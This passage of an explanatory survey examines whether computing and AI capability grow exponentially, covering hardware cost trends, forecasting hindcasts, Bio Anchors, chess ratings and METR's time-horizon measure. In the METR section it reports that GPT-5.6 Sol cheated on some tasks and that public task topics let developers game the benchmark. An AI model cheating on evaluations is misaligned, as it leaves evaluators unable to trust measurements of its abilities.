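The fall in the cost of computing before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. In Nordhaus's test for a change of slope, 1944 was the most likely break, though the test could not exclude the neighbouring years. The accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are far too large to be chance. The small differences in slope between 1945 and 1975 could be chance, so a constant exponential describes those three decades well. The slowdown after 1975 is a borderline case, and Nordhaus could not explain it. When he compared typical machines decade by decade, the slowdown seemed to begin in the 1960s.

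Both accelerations coincide with a change in how Nordhaus measured speed, and such a change can create a false bend in the curve. He used addition times until about 1944, then mostly instructions per second, and from 1984 scores on standard sets of programs. To check the effect of these changes, he had a modern PC perform huge numbers of additions and multiplications and compared it with a person working by hand. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful, while his chained index gave 410 billion. The changes of measure therefore caused no large net error over the whole period, though errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The data from before 1945 are poor, with prices and speeds that he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 early technologies.

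### Two S-curves, or six, in Intel's chips

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied transistors per square millimetre in the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and later from Intel. Density excludes the gains from making chips bigger, which matter less here because chip area doubled only every 8.3 years.

They first fitted two exponentials, one up to the early 1970s that doubled every 17 months and one afterwards that doubled every 33 months. The misses were strongly correlated, and every value since 1999 was above the line. They then fitted the sum of two logistic curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008. Each took 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The ceilings were roughly 3,000 and 10 million transistors per square millimetre. (The paper's table gives 1,000 for the first, but this lies outside its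 own confidence interval and is probably a misprint.)

The two S-curves scored −40 and the two exponentials −26 on a version of the AIC for small samples, where lower is better. The difference of 14 nominally favours the S-curves by a factor of e^7, or about 1,100, but this overstates the evidence because the calculation treats each year's error as independent. Six S-curves scored slightly better, at −46, though Burg and Ausubel first searched the data for spurts of growth and then fitted a curve to each one. This procedure is likely to find waves even in irregular growth.

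The second S-curve had already reached about 91% of its ceiling by 2013, the last year in the data, so density should have grown by at most another tenth. Yet the figures from Soft Machines described earlier show density growing for about a decade after 2012. Burg and Ausubel had expected one or two further waves, which could account for this growth. But their account is hard to refute, because they can attribute any growth beyond the old ceiling to a new wave. Testing it would require a long pause in growth or a forecast of when the next wave should begin.

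### How one history can fit all three

These studies agree more than their titles suggest. In the six-wave version of Intel's history, density typically rose tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, which matches the rate of Burg and Ausubel's second exponential. Over several waves, this growth would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

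*The Real Cost of Sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes the roughly exponential trends in chips as many S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation. If innovations arrive at regular intervals and each brings the same percentage gain, the total approximates an exponential. If the intervals keep shrinking, from nine years to eight and then seven, growth is superexponential. If no new innovation arrives, the total levels off, and the whole history becomes one large S-curve.

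A fixed set of innovations is not enough for steady growth. Ge and colleagues consider a case where several technologies multiply one another's effects and reach the midpoints of their S-curves one after another. In their formula, the growth rate falls each time a technology matures, although they describe progress as exponential until the last midpoint. With three equally fast technologies, the rate drops from three units to two, then one, then almost zero.

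The period covered also matters. The slow decades of mechanical calculators make growth look superexponential in the six long series, and Nordhaus's data show the same acceleration in the 1940s. Burg and Ausubel's data start in 1959, after that acceleration, and show slower growth in the later years. Nordhaus's data end in 2006, when prices were halving in just over a year. The slower progress of GPUs after that, described earlier, suggests this pace did not last, although the two measures differ.

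### How much a physical limit matters

Physics limits how densely and how fast a machine of a given size can compute, so hardware performance cannot grow exponentially forever. We can't infer from this alone whether growth will slow in the next few decades. Burg and Ausubel cite estimates that the fundamental limits are many orders of magnitude beyond what factories can make today. Suppose the limit on some measure is a million times its current level, and the measure doubles every two years. A million is about 2^20, so there is room for about 20 more doublings, which would take 40 years.

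Large errors in the limit change that date only slightly. If the true limit is ten times further away, growth can continue for another log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings, which take 6.6 years. If it is a thousand times further away, growth can continue for another ten doublings, or 20 years. An error in the doubling time matters much more. If performance doubles every three years instead of every two, the original 20 doublings take 60 years instead of 40.

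In a logistic curve that starts out doubling every two years, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the slowdown by 6.6 years but does not make it more gradual. Wherever the ceiling is, the growth rate falls from 90% of its initial value to 50% in ln(9)/g, or 6.3 years, where g is the initial continuous growth rate. Someone who waits for the first visible slowing gets only a few years' warning, even after a century of steady growth.

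Practical limits usually take effect before fundamental ones. Burg and Ausubel consider heat and the rising cost of factories at least as important as the fundamental limits. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising long before any fundamental limit would have.

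## How accurate have exponential forecasts been?

Researchers have tested exponential forecasts against the past costs of dozens of technologies, including transistors, memory chips and hard disks. Judging by the errors they found, a ten-year forecast of a hardware cost usually gets the direction right but can easily be several times too high or too low. The tests did not include algorithms, and few forecasts of algorithmic progress have been checked.

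### Forecasting the past

To make a hindcast, a researcher picks a date in the past, makes a forecast from only the data available by then, and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date turns a few decades of data into hundreds of forecasts.

Forecasting later values from earlier data is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the data, because the later values cannot influence the forecast. When an analyst fits a line to a whole series, any change in trend tilts the line towards the new values, so the errors look smaller than those of a forecast made at the time. A flexible formula can also fit old data closely by matching random variation. Nagy and colleagues found this problem in a formula from Nordhaus that makes cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so inaccurate and inconsistent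 that they dropped it from their comparison.

The researcher in a hindcast chooses the data and method after the results are known, so a hindcast is still weaker evidence than a successful forecast published in advance, such as Moore's 1965 forecast for 1975.

### A trend line or a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made hindcasts for 53 technologies. They wrote Moore's law, in its loose sense of a steady exponential fall in cost, as a random walk with drift:

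y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost of one unit, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. If costs are falling, μ is negative. Without the shocks, y would follow a straight line and the cost would fall exponentially.

Analysts more often use a fixed trend line, y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), in which each shock e(t) affects only one year. Suppose a cost has halved every year, from 16 to 8 to 4, but then a shortage keeps it at 4 instead of 2. The fixed line still gives a forecast of 1 for the following year. The random walk starts from the latest cost, so its forecast is 2, and all its later forecasts are also twice those of the fixed line.

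The two models also differ in how uncertain a distant forecast should be. If the analyst knows the fixed line exactly, a ten-year forecast is as accurate as a one-year forecast. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the error grows with the horizon even if the analyst knows μ exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

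### The 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen at a statistically significant rate. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

Each forecast used only the latest six years of costs, which give m = 5 yearly changes. The researchers estimated the drift as the average of these changes, (y(t) − y(t−m))/m, and extended it from the latest cost. They made every forecast the data allowed, 6,391 in all, up to 20 years ahead.

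Long data series produce far more forecasts than short ones. Based on the lengths of the series, about 20% of the forecasts are for American milk, which has 79 years of data, and about 16% are for the four kinds of hardware combined. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally does not change the overall results.

### How the error grows

In the random walk, a forecast can go wrong because the estimated drift is wrong or because new shocks arrive. The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m around the true drift. A forecast for τ years ahead repeats that mistake τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ². The τ new shocks add a variance of K² each. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

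K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(10 + 100/5) = 30K² with five yearly changes of past data and K²(10 + 100/20) = 15K² with twenty. Four times as much data therefore halves the variance, which reduces the typical error by 29%. Even unlimited past data could not bring the variance below 10K², because past data cannot predict future shocks.

In practice, forecasters also have to estimate K. Estimating it multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five yearly changes but only 1.12 for twenty. Forecasters with little data should therefore be especially cautious about the stated margin of error.

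The actual squared errors were still about twice as large as this simple model implies. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

They set θ, which controls this autocorrelation, to 0.63. A shock that raises a cost by 10% in one year therefore raises it by about another 6% the next. This leaves the forecasts unchanged but widens their margins of error, because shocks have a larger lasting effect and distort the estimated drift more.

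The table applies both versions of the model to ten-year forecasts, using K = 0.24 for transistors and K = 0.38 for DRAM. The last two columns show one standard deviation as a factor. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than that factor in either direction.

| Yearly changes used | Shocks | Error variance | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independent | 30K² | 3.7 | 8.0 |
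| 5 | Autocorrelated | 51K² | 5.5 | 15 |
| 20 | Independent | 15K² | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 | Autocorrelated | 27K² | 3.5 | 7.2 |

These errors are large, but the expected changes are much larger. At its average rate in the data, the cost of a transistor falls about 150-fold in ten years, so a 3.5-fold error means that the cost reaches the forecast level about two and a half years early or late. For DRAM, whose cost falls about 90-fold, a 7.2-fold error means more than four years. Even with these margins, a jump like the fivefold rise in retail memory prices in the year to August 2026 should almost never happen, because it is more than five times K away from DRAM's average yearly change.

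The direction of change is less certain when progress is slower. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year, with K = 0.15. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to estimate a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Do the hindcasts support constant growth?

To test the model's fit, Farmer and Lafond simulated many data sets of the same size and made the same forecasts from them. With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon from one to 20 years. But they had chosen θ to produce this match. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies, the average was only about 0.25, a value the test rejected. The higher value may partly make up for something missing from the model, such as changes in the underlying rate of progress.

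The choice of technologies also relied on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear power, for example, because its costs had not fallen, but nobody could have known that when the first plants opened. The results therefore show how accurate forecasts were for technologies that improved, and a forecaster cannot be sure that a new technology will improve.

Forecast errors kept falling as the researchers increased the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16. This is some evidence that growth rates were fairly stable, because if they often changed, older data would be misleading and could easily make forecasts worse. Less than a third of the technologies had enough data for longer windows, so the test provides little evidence about stability over many decades. Costs also tended to fall somewhat less than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though there was much less data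 at that range.

Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the rate at which costs fell. Transistors were steadier than expected from this formula and DRAM was slightly less steady, but both were much more volatile than most of the chemicals. A method that works well for polystyrene can therefore leave a wide margin of error for memory chips.

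Expert judgement is not necessarily safer than extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They suggest using both expert judgement and simple extrapolation, because the errors of extrapolation have at least been measured.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare several explanations of falling costs across 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law and a rule proposed by Goddard, in which cost depends on the current year's production rather than cumulative production, as it would if costs fell only because factories were running at larger scale.

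Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law, which did slightly worse at long horizons. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, but all these differences were small. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so accuracy depended more on which technology was being forecast than on which law was used. The price of beer, for example, was among the easiest to predict.

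Nagy and colleagues fitted fixed trend lines, which Farmer and Lafond later found less accurate at short horizons than a model in which random shocks accumulate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* used this kind of model to repeat the comparison for 51 technologies. Wright's law again forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, even though the researchers gave it each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

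In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecast errors also had the same sign and a similar size. When costs fell more slowly than Moore's law predicted, they usually fell more slowly than Wright's law predicted too.

The laws fit the hardware data about equally well. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost that each law leaves unexplained, so a lower value means a better fit.

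| Hardware | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.202 | 0.227 |

Wright's law fits slightly better for transistors and DRAM, and Moore's law for hard disks and laser diodes. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same error variance, K²(τ + τ²/m). Uneven production growth would help Wright's law, because a forecaster could see more clearly how cost responds to production. It multiplies the τ²/m term by

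r² / (r² + s²)

where r is the average growth rate of cumulative production, assumed to be the same in the past and future, and s is its standard deviation. For DRAM, r = 0.634 and s = 0.133, so the term shrinks by only about 4%.

Steady growth in production makes the two laws' forecasts nearly identical whether or not experience lowers costs, so their near tie doesn't show why costs fall. Wright's law was more accurate than Goddard's, which suggests that past production matters as well as current scale, but a simple time trend does almost as well as Wright's law without any production data.

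Other research is divided on whether Wright's law or a time trend predicts costs better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law far better than a time trend. Alberth forecast costs after a given number of doublings of production, not after a given number of years. The paper also cites work by Magee and colleagues, who measured experience by the number of patents granted each year. They found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. But patents measure invention better than they measure manufacturing experience, so this is only indirect evidence against Wright's law.

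The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the trend. If producing more chips makes them cheaper, a government could make costs fall faster by buying more of them. If costs depend only on time, buying more would not help. Nagy and colleagues could not tell which is true because their data included too few technologies whose production had not grown exponentially.

### Forecasts of software efficiency

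The hindcasts cannot show whether algorithms improve predictably, because none of the data series measures the number of operations an algorithm needs. The data are mostly unit costs of chemicals, hardware, energy equipment and other manufactured goods. Many algorithms also improve in rare, large steps, so six years of data might contain no improvement, and a forecast based on those years would predict no progress.

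One prominent forecast of software efficiency comes from Bio Anchors, a model Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 to predict when AI would transform the world. It separately forecast the price of computing, spending and algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares these forecasts with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts for price and spending were fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated that their efficiency tripled each year, a 200% increase.

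Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for more general AI because researchers cannot yet work directly on a system that nobody has built, as they can on a narrow, well-defined test.

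| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown's trend, extended | 1.7 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 3.0 | 243 |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the forecast was 65 times too low after five years. Extending the published trend without adjustment would still have given a forecast 18 times too low. Alexander blames the choice of test. By 2020, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced AI systems had much more room to improve.

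The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because nobody has measured the outcome well. The threefold rate matches Epoch AI's 2024 study, whose data run from 2012 to 2023. Most of those years came before the forecast, so part of the apparent forecasting error is a disagreement about past rates. The much higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would make the forecast far less accurate, while Byrnes's narrower estimate for learning algorithms is about the same as Cotra's figure. Strictly speaking, Cotra was forecasting how the compute needed to train a transformative AI system would change, which no one can measure until such a system exists.

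Cotra's model also gave algorithmic efficiency a single growth rate instead of a range of rates with probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that this made the model overconfident. Farmer and Lafond could base a range for hardware on thousands of forecast errors, but the record for AI efficiency is short, and even estimates of past progress differ.

Forecasting tournaments could eventually supply better evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, specialists did about as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. But the questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the overall result is weak evidence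 about software forecasts. Nobody can yet check the participants' forecasts of how much more efficiently developers would be able to train ImageNet classifiers by 2030.

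## Does exponential growth in computing show up in what AI systems do?

The length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, have risen by a roughly constant 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The two trends are consistent because the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of task length.

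Compute and efficiency are inputs, and their growth does not guarantee equal growth in results, as measured by task length and test scores. Kurzweil accepted this in 2001, when he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability.

### Chess ratings and the choice of unit

In chess, which has one of the longest records of results, the best programs' ratings rose linearly while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew exponentially. Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998) charts the rise in ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Over about the same period, the number of move sequences grew ten-million-fold, or about 48% a year.

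The way chess programs search offers a likely explanation. If looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of sequences by b, looking d steps ahead takes N = b^d sequences. Therefore

d = ln N / ln b

and when N grows exponentially, d grows linearly. If each extra step adds a similar number of rating points, the rating grows linearly too. Computing did not produce the whole rise, however. Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, better scoring of positions, and stored openings and endings.

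Progress in chess AI was very regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the ratings as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress and came partly from new hardware in the contest that produced the ratings.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to argue that exponential inputs can lead to linear results. Some readers objected that a linear rise in ratings is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepted the mathematics behind this objection in his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018). A program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially when its Elo rating R rises linearly. Replacing R with r = 10^(R/400) therefore turns the straight line into an exponential without changing any prediction. Player A's expected score against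 player B is then r_A / (r_A + r_B).

Felten preferred R because chess officials adopted it long before debates about AI and divide players into classes of equal width on that scale. One reader replied that games only show which player is better, so any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded this was arguably correct for chess, but he thought other tasks have a natural unit, such as the error rate in image recognition.

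The choice of unit also affects predictions about AI that improves itself. In an earlier post in the Princeton CITP series, Felten supposed that designing better machines is like chess, so that intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, dI/dt = c·ln I. Then I grows roughly as t·ln t, barely faster than a straight line. But with the unit J = e^I, the same equation becomes

dJ/dt = J·dI/dt = c·J·ln(ln J)

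The percentage growth rate of J is c·ln(ln J), which rises slowly, so J grows slightly faster than exponentially. The equation alone cannot show which description is right. That requires a unit with independent meaning, such as the speed or cost of the machines that the AI designs.

However, chess ratings have a ceiling whatever the unit. Felten imagines a program that errs in 1% of its moves, in games of 50 moves each. It makes one mistake every two games on average, so it plays about half its games perfectly and draws those against a perfect opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25%, which puts it at most about 200 points below perfect play. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. At 50 points a year, growth could continue for only a few years on either scale. In the comments, a correspondence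 chess master doubted that programs were so close to perfection and suggested testing them on positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which computers have already worked out perfect play.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's measure of task length has a unit with a meaning outside the test, the time that people need to do the same work. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hires skilled professionals and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

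P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon, h·4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β = 1. If β is the same for all models, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends for both.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the rate on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours,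 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The next table shows how the doubling time of the horizon depends on the tasks and the starting date. The last column converts the results for the new tasks to yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
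|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In the first row, METR kept the old results for models from before 2023, so the two sets of tasks agree partly because they share those results. In the other rows, the new tasks make progress look faster, even though the models had not changed. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

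The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 suggest that growth has sped up, but the 89-day figure is especially uncertain. Only 11 of the retested models led the field when they came out, and some of those came out before 2024. METR also gives no confidence interval for the figure. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling, and had less effect on older ones (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The true doubling time on these tasks is therefore probably somewhat longer than 89 days.

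METR fits an exponential because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, although an S-curve would also show no sign of slowing while far below its ceiling.

### Why the same progress can look linear

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a constant amount a year, not a constant percentage. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assumed that a model's score on a set of test questions depends on the model's capability C and the difficulty D of the questions:

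score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The steepness α differs between sets of questions. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. They did not use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forced capability to rise steadily. Yet the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI's index uses the same method with different units.

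Percentage growth is meaningless on such a scale because its zero is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. A rise from 150 to 165 points is 10% growth, but if Epoch AI had set the zero 100 points higher, the same progress would take the index from 50 to 65, which is 30% growth. Exponential growth is meaningful only for quantities with a non-arbitrary zero, such as time and money.

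METR's formula has the same structure as the one behind the index. Writing C for ln h and D for ln t turns METR's curve into

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(C − D)))

The logarithm of the time horizon therefore corresponds to capability, just as an Elo rating is the logarithm of r. The main difference is that METR gets D from how long people take on tasks, while Ho and colleagues infer it from how well AI models perform.

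To see whether the two measures agree in practice, Ho and colleagues compared them for models that had both. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. In minutes, the resulting formula is

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The table applies the formula to five models and compares the results with METR's measurements on the old tasks.

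| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula is off by up to a factor of two for individual models, but it fits the overall pattern. If C rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every four months. This is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The agreement is only weak confirmation because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data.

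Neither trend shows that hardware or algorithms improved exponentially, because developers also spent more. Ho and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, can be used to roughly separate the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms and data. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, compute adds about 0.24 units of capability a year, and better algorithms and data add about 0.30. This means that each year compute multiplies task length by 2.4, and algorithms and data multiply it by 3.0. The true split could be quite different, because the estimated benefit of extra compute is so uncertain. The contribution of compute also includes both better chips and spending more on chips.

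It is also unclear whether the horizon or the index better represents ability. The horizon is the natural measure if a two-hour task is twice as hard as a one-hour task, and progress is then exponential. But if each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, the index is the natural measure and progress is linear. People who want to know how much human work a system can take over have good reason to prefer hours, but only if the tasks resemble that work.

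### When the tests run out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that the best systems often fail, and it has few left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded collection as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

If a system usually succeeds even on the longest tasks, researchers have to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. Solving METR's formula for the horizon gives

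h = 16 × (7/3)^(1/β)

which is 46 hours if β = 0.8 and 87 hours if β = 0.5. A modest difference in the steepness of the curve almost doubles the result. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created a further problem by cheating on some tasks. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways.

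| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is over a year and a half of progress, so the choice of scoring rule affects the estimate more than a year of progress in the best models does.

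Measurements of earlier models had similar, smaller problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train a model for them, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. That post still accepts that the measure shows a trend over several years. One of the measure's creators wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision but that he stands by the core results.

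The trend may extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were often less reliable. Similar growth rates in many fields would make it less likely that the exponential trend comes from METR's choice of tasks, but they would not show that AI can do equally long tasks in every field.

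### The price of a result

Results can also improve because users pay for more computing each time they run a model. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. If users have to throw away failed attempts, the average cost of a finished task is

cost = price per token × tokens per attempt / chance of success

The price per token can fall while the cost per task rises. If the price per token falls to a fifth but a model writes twenty times as many tokens while it reasons, each attempt at a task costs four times as much. The cost per completed task then falls only if the success rate rises more than fourfold.

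Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

where s is the share of correct answers and t is the date in years. The price of a fixed score changes by a factor of e^(β₂) a year. The decline of 5 to 10 times a year described earlier applies to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the decline was almost half as large.

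How fast the price falls also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate for software is less certain because it uses only 21 prices from 19 models.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose exponentially, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of matching earlier models' best results fell exponentially. The cost rose because developers built larger models that also did more reasoning. In an extreme case, a version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on a set of visual puzzles.

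The cost of running a model affects how much progress a user with a fixed budget sees. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast test scores grew with and without adjusting for the cost of running the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the adjustment cut the rate of improvement roughly in half. It made much less difference on mathematics and software tests, possibly because developers improved those skills through extra training, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. The comparison shows only an association, because costlier models may also be better for other reasons. METR's formula does not include cost, so some of the growth in time horizons could also come from spending more on each attempt.

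### From completed tasks to finished software

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have results that a program can score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole.

The gap is also visible in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. One likely reason is that developers also have to decide what to build, check the code and fit it into existing programs. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and left all the other work unchanged. If coding took a share q of the original time, 30% more releases would imply

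(1 − q) + q/2.8 = 1/1.3

which gives q = 0.36. By the same reasoning as in Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also sped up the other work. The calculation is only an illustration, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% is the top of a range.

Felten expected this kind of shortfall well beyond software. He wrote that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people ten billion times happier, because they value what computers help them do rather than computing itself. In health, for example, he argued that each doubling of computing power can help researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health improves much more slowly than computing power does under Moore's law.

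## What would count as proof that growth is exponential?

Measurements can show that a quantity grew almost exponentially in the past, and experiments can help explain why, but neither can prove that the growth will continue. People who call computing exponential often make claims about its past growth, the cause and the future all at once, although each claim needs different evidence.

### What happened

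Data can nearly settle whether a measure grew exponentially between two past dates. This requires a fixed definition of the measure, complete data, and an exponential curve that predicts values withheld from the fit better than rival curves do. Moore's 1975 graph lacked a fixed definition because he had switched from the cheapest chip to the most complex one. Comparisons of optimization solvers lack complete data when they leave out problems that old solvers could not finish.

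The claim also needs a stated tolerance, because no real series is exactly exponential. In 1997, Intel's processors had about 40% of the transistors that doubling every two years since 1971 would have given them. That is within a factor of three of the prediction, but not within a factor of two.

A short series can pass a test only because it has too few values for the test to detect a problem. Farmer and Lafond's cost series often have only 15 or 20 values, and most are much too short for the standard test of whether shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond had to pool many technologies to get a clear result.

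### What caused it

A good fit doesn't identify the cause, because several theories predict the same curve when production grows steadily. Their predictions differ when production rises and then falls, as a factory's output does over five years in the table. The experience theory assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production to date, and the scale theory assumes the same fall with each doubling of yearly output. The time theory assumes that costs fall by 17% a year.

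| Year | Yearly output | Total made | Cost if experience matters | Cost if only time matters | Cost if only scale matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 | 83 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 53 | 69 | 64 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 49 | 57 | 80 |
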